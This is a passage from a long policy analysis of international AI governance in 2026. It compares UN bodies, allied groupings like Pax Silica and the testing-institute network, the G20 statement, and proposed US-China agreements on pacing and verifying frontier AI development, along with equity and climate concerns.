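The Dialogue may not last. Tanner and colleagues' guests understood its mandate to cover only one more session, while the Panel has three years. However, the resolution provides for a Dialogue every year and sets no end date, though it arranges sessions only for 2026 and 2027. It leaves the future of both bodies to the review of the Global Digital Compact, in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, so the Panel could also end before its members' terms do.

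Guterres, who spent years promoting both bodies, leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor may care less about them. Critics can reasonably ask why Washington should commit to a forum that could close within a year or so. Supporters can reply that participating would take only a few officials' time, and that the review gives the United States a chance to bargain over the mandate. It could offer to support renewal in return for a written limit on the Dialogue's role or stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the Panel. If it wanted to close the Dialogue, it would still need to persuade other governments.

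## The case for working only with allies

A government can want international cooperation on AI but think the UN is the wrong place for it. The AI Action Plan, in a passage Nextgov quotes, supports "likeminded nations working together" on AI that fits their shared values. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told partners to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing at the UN or in China's rival organization, IANS reports.

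Some policy analysts also favor small groups, often in a less combative tone. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the policy institute ORF America, Bean argues that no country can secure the AI supply chain alone, "not even the United States". The Atlantic Council, which criticized much of the Action Plan, has published advice on making Pax Silica work in *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*.

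The administration opposes global standards, but Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said in June that it was considering coordination with other countries on "real-world harms". Coordination and standards overlap, however. For example, two governments that want to warn each other about AI-enabled cyberattacks need a small common standard for what counts as one and how serious it is.

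### Speed, shared law and trust

A smaller group of governments should raise fewer objections and agree faster. Pax Silica has grown quickly, but the countries that sign its declaration commit to very little. The ten-member network of government testing institutes began in November 2024 and finished its first best-practice guide 20 months later, in July 2026. In September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel, which produced its first report 22 months later. The comparison is rough because the two documents are very different, but it gives little support to the idea that small groups are much faster at technical work.

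One argument for working only with allies is that countries with similar rules can accept each other's tests, so a company needs to prepare only one set of evidence. But American and European law are diverging. On a European tour in March 2026, Helberg said rules such as the EU's AI Act kill innovation, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026). The EU puts binding duties on developers of the largest models, while the American framework for testing models is officially voluntary.

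The best argument for small groups is trust, because some test results are too dangerous to share widely. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need detailed questions and correct answers, and an attacker could use both. Testers also discover jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Publishing the questions can also ruin the test, because they may end up in later models' training data. In an article summarized by AISI, Canada's AI safety institute says evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold this kind of material.

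A few governments with secure systems could exchange such material, but nobody would send it to 193 delegations. In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed to share findings and exchange staff between their testing institutes, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. An Australian minister presented the deal as cooperation among democracies.

The trust argument is a good reason to have a private channel among allies, but not to stay out of the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, which don't ask governments for secret test results. Britain has such channels and also supports the Panel. Of the ten members of the testing network, only the United States voted against appointing the Panel's experts.

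### The G7 and the OECD

The OECD publishes and periodically analyzes the reports that organizations submit under the G7's Hiroshima process. It released a second version of the reporting framework on May 28, 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. According to OECD (2026), the new version is simpler, covers AI agents, and lets model developers, application developers and organizations that only use AI focus on the questions relevant to them. More than 50 organizations promised to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, a preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the list at launch, though organizations can submit a report at any time.

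The form reaches more organizations, and a small business may learn something useful from filling it in, but the reports that matter for catastrophic risk come from perhaps a dozen laboratories. Participation is voluntary and organizations describe their own practices, so readers mostly have to trust a laboratory's account of what it does.

The OECD's other AI work mainly provides evidence for governments. It tracks national AI policies and keeps a catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy, and OECD ministers have welcomed plans for live data on computing capacity and investment. The United States pays to belong to the OECD, which assesses evidence on AI and makes no binding rules, yet it voted against a similar body at the United Nations. Many of the other OECD members are American allies, which is probably the difference that matters to the US government.

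### The network of testing institutes

In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They did so at a meeting in San Diego, which the American testing center hosted, and Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

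The institutes meet alongside large machine-learning conferences. Their July 2026 guide, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), covers automated tests of language models. It discusses capability elicitation, which means working hard to get a model's best performance. A model that testers prompt carelessly can look much safer than it is. The members plan to work next on testing AI agents.

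The network is probably the best evidence that the United States can shape common methods in a small group. Its guide builds on a document by NIST, which houses the American testing center. NIST also said that the members' preliminary consensus in February reflected many of the center's efforts.

Partners have some reason to doubt the center's neutrality. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's official duties, which include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring US "dominance" of international AI standards. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An ally that receives a reassuring American test result may wonder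 whether scientists or political staff had final authority over it.

The network, the best-known small group for AI testing, publishes work about method. Allies seem to arrange the sharing of secret findings in pairs, as Britain and Australia did, rather than through the network. The main advantage that supporters claim for small groups, the ability to share such findings, therefore exists mostly outside it.

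### Pax Silica

Helberg describes Pax Silica as part of a race that the United States must win by having the best technology, the largest share of the world market and secure supply chains. In remarks that the Hudson Institute published, he said rivals use other countries' dependence on their supplies "as a leash".

A country joins by signing the general declaration. Washington then makes separate agreements with individual partners according to what each can contribute, such as minerals, chip factories or ports. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at the June 2026 summit, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands. Three months earlier, EU member states had refused to let the European Commission open talks on joining. At the time, the EU was also working on a plan to reduce its strategic dependence on others, especially for chips.

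At the same summit the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement on AI. The text, which Tokyo published as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, has three priorities:

- regulation that encourages innovation and investment
- cooperation on energy, minerals, chips and skilled workers, and possibly joint exports of AI technology
- private investment in data centers, computing power and both open and closed AI models

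The statement refers to "secure and trusted" AI but contains nothing about governments testing models for dangerous abilities or reporting incidents to each other. It could help partners build more AI, but it is not yet an alternative to the UN bodies for managing the dangers that their supporters worry about.

*Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) calls Pax Silica's members "like-minded", but they include Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, none of which is a democracy. The members share an interest in reliable supplies and American technology, which is enough for trade in chips but may not be for exchanging dangerous test results.

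Many people complain mainly that they can't tell what Pax Silica will do. Guests at the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues organized questioned what it had to offer without a public framework or roadmap. Bean, a supporter, acknowledges that it leaves out Canada and Mexico and that critics call it nonbinding, unfocused and centered on the United States. Bean found few tangible results by the summer and wanted firm announcements of investments, mineral purchases or construction by the initiative's first anniversary in December 2026.

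Two projects were fairly concrete. The Foundry School, with Stanford University, is meant to train workers. Pax Pass is a pilot in Panama's ports that would record where chips and minerals come from and speed them through customs. Bean points out that the tracking data could also help enforce export controls. A July notice offered funding for three agreements of between $1 million and $50 million.

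The administration gave a partial answer on November 15, 2026, when the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The declaration describes the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that the signatories want to protect, and the announcement proposes five working groups. One would cover the security and resilience of AI, and it might take on Helberg's coordination on real-world harms.

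This is more of a plan than existed in July, but the declaration contains no deadlines, budget or assigned tasks, and fewer than half of Pax Silica's signatories signed it. A footnote explains that for some participants "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence". Those participants were evidently willing to accept Washington's new term in the text without adopting it themselves.

### The G20 statement that China signed

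The United States used its 2026 G20 presidency to write a text on AI with a much less friendly group, which includes China and Russia. Ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on a statement on September 2. "We had all 20 countries agree," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

The statement covers innovation policy, AI in public services, skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. It asks members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" while still allowing international discussions, a position very close to the American one. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which accompany the statement, advise governments to use existing rules for each sector where possible, write new ones only to fill gaps,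 and consider the disadvantages of adopting a technology late. They also advise keeping international cooperation voluntary. Neither text mentions catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

China signed the statement, which the Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents as the start of an American answer to China's new organization. China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, told the same meeting that the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards, Yicai reports. Beijing could accept the text because it gives up nothing by doing so. But when G20 finance ministers raised trade imbalances and debt, China objected to parts of their statement, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

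The G20 result somewhat weakens the case for working only with allies. The United States got its language on sovereignty into a text that its main rival accepted, so rules negotiated with rivals do not always hurt the United States. It helped that the United States held the chair and was asking for very little.

### Who is left out

A group limited to allies leaves out China, the second-largest AI power. Supporters reasonably reply that allies don't need Beijing's help to test models that anyone can download. The American center did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But allies can run such tests only after release, when nobody can recall the copies, and they can't test models that a Chinese laboratory keeps to itself.

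Most developing countries are also outside these groups, although the OECD works with over 100 countries and Pax Silica has added members in Latin America and Central Asia. Many governments care less about membership than about access to good AI, and Washington has damaged its own case on access. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government held back Anthropic's most advanced models in June, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Bean warns that partners who see no clear benefit may choose less secure alternatives.

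Several guests at the July discussion also feared that Pax Silica and China's organization would together divide AI governance further into two camps. The concern applies much more to Pax Silica, whose founder talks openly about winning a race, than to a network that compares test methods. Defenders can say that Washington did not start the division, since China proposed its organization five months before Pax Silica began.

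The two camps have not been very cohesive so far. India signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15, but later that month it voted with China for the Russian draft resolution on the UN's AI bodies.

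## The case for narrow agreements with China and other leading powers

Some heads of AI companies, security scholars and campaigners for a treaty on advanced AI want a few enforceable agreements among the countries that build the most capable systems, starting with the United States and China. They reason that a group of allies cannot slow down Chinese laboratories and that a UN forum cannot slow down laboratories anywhere. Their proposals range from a hotline to a halt to all frontier training.

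### What the company heads asked for

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both addressed the Security Council on September 23, 2026. According to Xinhua, Amodei asked for:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents

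Altman also wanted common standards, fast reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other of new weaknesses. In Xinhua's account, he did not propose the weapons ban or a verification system. According to The Korea Times, he told the Council that rival countries had worked together before when a powerful new technology appeared.

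In *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Amodei offered the weapons ban as a place to start. The ban would add less to international law than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members, including China and the United States, to develop biological weapons by any method and requires them to outlaw the work at home. But the convention has no inspection system and sets no rules for AI developers. A useful new agreement would have to fill those gaps, for instance by requiring companies to test whether their models give dangerous help.

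In 2025, Trump offered an AI system to verify compliance with the convention (quoted in Fluegel, 2025). He wants to use AI to catch weapons makers, while Amodei wants to stop AI from helping them. Either plan would need other governments to cooperate.

### Proposals to slow AI down

The more contentious idea is to slow AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. It warns that AI's capabilities could soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

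The letter asks for the means to slow down later and does not call for a slowdown now. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, differed in what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach would be better than panic in a crisis.

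Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, the policy professional Aditya Sinha describes the international part of the proposal as four ascending levels. The table lists these levels, what each would require of inspectors, and what a country might gain by cheating.

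| Proposed agreement | What a partner would have to check | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help with biological weapons | Whether developers test for it and block it | Small, if the main fear is terrorists |
| Safety tests before release | The results, and that the released model is the one tested | Some time and secrecy |
| A speed limit on AI that improves AI | Research inside laboratories and data centers | Possibly the lead |
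| A full pause | That nobody is training advanced models anywhere | Probably the lead |

Amodei thinks a full pause is unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He also wants tighter export controls, and argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give the United States and China more room to negotiate limits.

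In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation with five rules, none of which would bind a Chinese company. The first three would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model could help build its successors. The fifth would let the government block the training or use of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centers.

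The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal, suggesting that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Any limit on the pace of AI development needs a quantity that both sides can measure, and the two leading American companies have not yet agreed on one.

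Campaigners for a treaty want far more than narrow agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments stop it. Its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. Existing AI services could continue.

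The draft's ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, so it would rule out training most new frontier models. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The AI company heads have not asked for anything like it, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

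### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed mainly to talk and to warn each other. Trump and Xi first announced at a meeting in Beijing that official AI talks would resume, according to *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings conversation between former American officials Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman. Hass called the Biden administration's one attempt at such talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. He and Edelman argue for trying again because, although neither government trusts the other, both fear terrorists with AI-designed pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure.

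After the Washington summit in September 2026, the White House announced in a fact sheet a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), China also confirmed the channel and faster work on military crisis communications.

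According to the fact sheet, the dialogue would next meet by November. In early December it was still unclear whether that meeting had taken place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, but their conversation does not replace a meeting of officials who can decide what counts as an incident and who answers the phone.

The Shenzhen statements are less well supported than the September ones. The evidence for the joint guardrails is Trump's remarks, and the evidence for the agreement on military decisions is Bessent's word, with no written statement to confirm it, VOA reports.

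Bessent's wording also leaves the scope of the agreement open. In a CNBC interview on November 20, he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that chose its own target might violate the first version but not the second. By comparison, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their published accounts.

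| Subject | Basis | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | White House fact sheet, September | Agenda, and whether it met by November |
| Incident channel | Fact sheet, confirmed by Beijing | Which incidents count and what each side must disclose |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks, November | All details |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November | Which decisions, and whether China describes the agreement in the same way |

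Nothing in the table limits what either country may build, but a working incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company's network, the Chinese government might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack, and a quick, credible explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation.

### How one country could check another

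A promise to report accidents needs little verification, but a limit on training needs a great deal. Most plans begin with hardware, because few companies can make advanced AI chips and large numbers of them are hard to hide. Suppose two governments agreed to declare every training run above 10^26 operations. They could check each other in roughly five steps:

1. Each government declares its advanced chips, the data centers that house them, and its large training runs.
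2. The other compares the declaration with chipmakers' sales records, customs data, electricity use and satellite pictures of large data centers.
3. Inspectors visit declared sites and count the chips.
4. Inspectors check what the chips have been doing.
5. Investigators interview staff and protect whistleblowers, who may know about sites or projects that the government left out.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method for the fourth step, which is the hardest. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a record of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would later give inspectors enough information about its declared training run to show that the run had produced those records. A mismatch would show that the chips had been used for something else. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, since a country could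 otherwise train in secret on unlisted chips.

Large training runs are easier for inspectors to find than small ones. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 40 megawatts, enough for some 30,000 American homes. Intelligence agencies have a reasonable chance of finding a site like that. A run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty, would need only about 290 chips for the same period, and those would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

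A country could also hide forbidden work in a declared building. The New Indian Express observes that a data center training its own successor looks the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes. The country could also split a large run between sites, or rent chips in a third country through a front company. The size of a run is also hard for outsiders to judge. Kaplan wrote in December that public estimates of the computing power used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high.

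Better ideas, such as a new training method that one researcher can explain to another in an afternoon, leave no physical trace. Inspectors could look for them only with access to researchers and their code. Each government would worry about espionage, because an inspector with that access could learn how to copy its models. Amodei wants American companies to guard their models and training secrets more closely, which would make foreign inspection harder to accept.

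Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. But many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. Governments could begin counting chips, visiting sites and interviewing staff much sooner. These measures would probably be enough to verify an agreement to declare very large data centers, but not a speed limit on self-improving AI.

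In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification now, although they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. Starting now is sensible because verification technology takes years to develop, and a government that starts only after a disaster will have to choose between an agreement it cannot check and no agreement.

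### Cheating and falling computing needs

The New Indian Express compares Amodei's plan with two Cold War agreements. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests. The SALT agreements of the 1970s, which Amodei offers as a model for his speed limit, capped missiles that satellites could count, whereas nobody can yet measure the rate at which AI improves itself.

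Better instruments would help only if both countries wanted to stop. The same article describes a model of a race between two countries, from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against AI risks. In one situation, called Trust, both countries would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat. Verification could solve that problem. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind speeds up to overtake it. According to the model, Subversion ends when the country behind comes to see catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect.

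It is hard to tell which situation describes China. Edelman reports hearing from Beijing that AI is moving faster than even the Chinese government can keep up with, which he found significant. Xi has spoken of keeping AI under human control but has not accepted any limit on Chinese laboratories. Much of the case for an ambitious deal depends on whether Chinese leaders privately fear losing control of AI, which is hard to judge from their speeches.

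American policy also combines cooperation with China and efforts to stay ahead of it. Two days before the White House announced the September summit's results, Amodei asked the Security Council for global cooperation, but in an essay that month he wanted the lead over China to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The state-run Global Times called his plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On November 16, the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again. Supporters of the controls can argue that a bigger lead gives Washington more to bargain with and more time to be careful. But Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which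 American weapons makers need, and it has little reason to accept a freeze that would keep it in second place.

Even two honest governments would have trouble with a fixed limit on computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that AI algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 H100 chips to train today would take about 4,800 in a year and 800 in two. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites, and a threshold that at first covered only a few giant companies would later cover universities or miss dangerous models.

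The draft treaty tries to solve this by banning research that makes training more efficient. That is logical, but it would require governments to restrict research as well as hardware, which is much more intrusive and revives the fear of tyranny. A less drastic answer is to treat computing limits as temporary and use the time they provide to improve safeguards. The limits would still help, because leading developers also need many chips to run experiments and large numbers of AI agents.

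Falling computing needs weaken the smaller agreements much less, because a country can report an incident regardless of the size of the model that caused it. Cheating on these agreements also matters less, since a government that hides an accident gains very little over one that reports its own.

### Whether the companies are protecting themselves

Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire regulation and operate it for their own benefit. If a powerful model needed a certificate before release, the leading companies could get one most easily. Amodei's proposed export controls would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and he made his proposals around the time of the company's stock market listing.

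Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the September essay, but none of them named a rate of progress they would accept, so the endorsements committed them to nothing specific. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and plans to try a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research. Such delays are a real disadvantage in a close race, though 14 days is far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require.

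AI laboratories invite their own evaluators, contract with them and keep a limited power to redact what they publish. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares these evaluators, work for the state. China would have no reason to trust an evaluator chosen by an American company, so an international agreement would need inspectors whom both governments accept.

The companies' self-interest is a reason to let governments write the terms, but it does not make the proposals wrong, and the companies know more than anyone else about what their unreleased models can do. Bengio warned the Security Council against accepting the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, and he called the race "the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Washington could already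 make American companies slow down, with almost no preparation. The United States would lose some ground by doing so, but it could offer Beijing the slowdown in exchange for the same restraint.

### The countries outside the deal

Two governments could agree faster than 193, but they would be deciding how fast to develop a technology used worldwide. Sinha points out that every measure in Amodei's essay for slowing China would also slow countries behind it, such as India. Those countries would bear some of the burden of an agreement without having any say in it, and they might reasonably suspect that the two governments wanted to preserve their own lead.

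A strict deal would also need other governments' help. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips with machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the second step of verification depends on records held outside the United States and China. Chinese companies also rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and laboratories could move forbidden work there if the governments of those countries refused to admit inspectors.

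Edelman expects talks between the United States and China to remain central because the two countries have the most to gain and lose. He also wants a role for international organizations, though he doubts that one agency could handle every AI problem or keep up with the technology. The United States and China could agree between themselves on the first rules for incidents or testing, then open those rules to other countries. Countries that joined later would have had no part in the drafting, a complaint many developing countries already make about AI governance.

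## How fairness and climate are weighed against global coordination

Governments left out of a deal between the United States and China would mostly ask for computing power, skilled people and a say in the rules. Many would also want AI talks to cover the electricity and water that data centers use. The Trump administration sees such requests as a reason to distrust international bodies, while the governments making them see them as the main reason to have those bodies.

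### Three incompatible views

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that concerns such as climate or equity "become excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization." This is a claim about motives, so it is hard to test, and he did not name anyone acting in bad faith. It is easier to defend the more modest point that an organization with a duty to make AI fair could claim authority over much more than one that only compares safety tests, since almost every use of AI affects fairness somehow.

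The Group of 77 and Guterres take nearly the opposite view. According to the United Nations, when the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called capacity-building and meaningful participation core priorities. In Geneva the following July, Guterres asked that developing countries be guaranteed access to AI and that all AI data centers run on renewable energy by 2030. If coordination only made laboratories in California safer, most Group of 77 governments would still depend on systems they can't build or check.

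A third group wants governments to deal first with harms that are already happening at home, such as biased decisions, lost jobs, higher power bills and emissions. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom and abundance both exaggerate what AI can do and distract from the people it already hurts. AI has since become much more capable, which weakens their claim about exaggeration more than their claim about present harms.

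Kamala Harris took a milder position in London in November 2023, drawing attention to AI's present harms while still treating extinction as a risk. *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) describes a man who loses his health coverage, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a father whom police wrongly jail because of biased facial recognition. Harris also said that threats to humanity's existence "demand global action", and defined AI safety as covering the "full spectrum" of risk. She announced an American institute to test AI models and an initial $200 million from ten philanthropies for purposes such as protecting workers and preventing discrimination.

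Many Americans who campaign on present harms in 2026 don't discuss extinction. In Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door. He called building data centers in mainly Black communities an environmental justice issue.

The complaint also comes from poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a 2024 essay, repeats a charge that rich countries' talk of existential risk means "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering." The essay does not dismiss existential risk entirely. It also says that Western lists of immediate harms miss much of what happens in the global South, such as misinformation in Kenya.

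Kratsios wants equity and climate removed from the UN's AI agenda, the Group of 77 wants development near the top, and many critics of existential-risk talk would rather put the effort into domestic law. They could disagree about the agenda even if they all agreed that all the harms are real. Kratsios also dismisses concerns about extinction, equity and climate together, although people who worry about extinction and people who worry about bias have often competed for attention.

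### What the AI divide consists of

According to the UN Innovation Network, the co-chairs called for "capacity, not access alone" in their summary of the Geneva session. Access lets people use AI, but they need capacity to shape it. A clinic in Malawi with a phone and a chatbot has access, but it would need much more to check whether the chatbot's answers are right in Chichewa, adapt the chatbot to local diseases, or change supplier if the price went up.

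The divide begins with internet access, since 2.2 billion people are still offline. The gap in computing power is wider, and there are also shortages of skills, local-language data and competent regulators. Tanner and colleagues report that the Scientific Panel attributes the divide to differences in countries' capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that groups of countries pool their computing resources and expertise to depend less on American and Chinese systems. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative develops models in African languages and sells services in local currencies. But Chatham House accepts that linking such efforts through the UN cannot counter American and Chinese dominance.

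The Trump administration agrees that there is a divide. Kratsios said in New Delhi that developing countries were falling behind at a "fundamental inflection point", and offered trade and aid as the answer:

- AI programs at the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and other agencies, to help developing countries pay for American AI
- a National Champions Initiative, which would fit partner countries' own companies into the American system
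- a Tech Prosperity Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps whose volunteers would help set up AI in public services

The American offer could put working systems in schools and hospitals sooner than a UN resolution would. Kratsios also promised that partners would own the infrastructure American companies build for them. But the offer gives partners no say over the most advanced models, and the American government showed in June 2026 that it can hold such models back. The Group of 77 wants some say over them, which is probably why it is still interested in the UN despite the American offer.

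In the consultations before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online (2026). The organizations and individuals who sent submissions chose to take part, so their views may not represent world opinion, and the rankings don't show how strongly each group preferred its first choice to its second. Governments also have a practical reason to ask for capacity, because a minister can more easily obtain a training program or a supercomputer for their country than a lower risk of disaster.

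Calls for limits on AI also come from the Global South, so the result isn't simply a split between poor countries that want money and rich ones that want safety. The Global South Alliance (2026), a civil society coalition, told the organizers that agreement on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that everyone considers unacceptable, would be a critical outcome. Its red lines concern human rights, democracy and social well-being, so they are broader than limits on catastrophic risk.

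### How development wording enters AI texts

In 2015 all UN members, including the United States, adopted the 2030 Agenda, which contains 17 nonbinding Sustainable Development Goals on subjects such as poverty, health, gender equality and climate. Diplomats drafting a new resolution often copy wording from earlier ones, because governments have already accepted it and renegotiating it takes time. A text on cybersecurity or AI can therefore include a paragraph on the goals that has little to do with its subject.

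In March 2025, US representative Edward Heartney told the UN General Assembly that his government "rejects and denounces" the 2030 Agenda and its goals and would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course, according to *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena* (Besheer, 2025). The Assembly was voting on an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence, which the United States opposed.

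American diplomats have since responded in two main ways. One is to dissociate, which lets a text pass by consensus while the United States records that it does not accept certain paragraphs. They did this with the UN cybersecurity report that autumn. The United States said that references to gender and the development goals "have no place in a report on cyberspace stability".

The other response is to vote against the text, as the United States did on December 10, 2025, when the General Assembly considered a Ukrainian resolution on the lasting effects of the 1986 Chornobyl nuclear disaster. The resolution encouraged international cooperation toward the development goals. It passed by 97 to 8, with 39 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Omnibus Humanitarian Text Withdrawn after Decades of General Assembly Consensus*. Russia, Belarus and China also voted no. The American delegate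 said her country opposed the resolution because its references to the 2030 Agenda promoted "soft global governance", as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Chornobyl* (2025). She added that American support for nuclear safety would continue, Kyiv Post's *US Votes Against UN Resolution on Chornobyl Disaster* (2025) reports.

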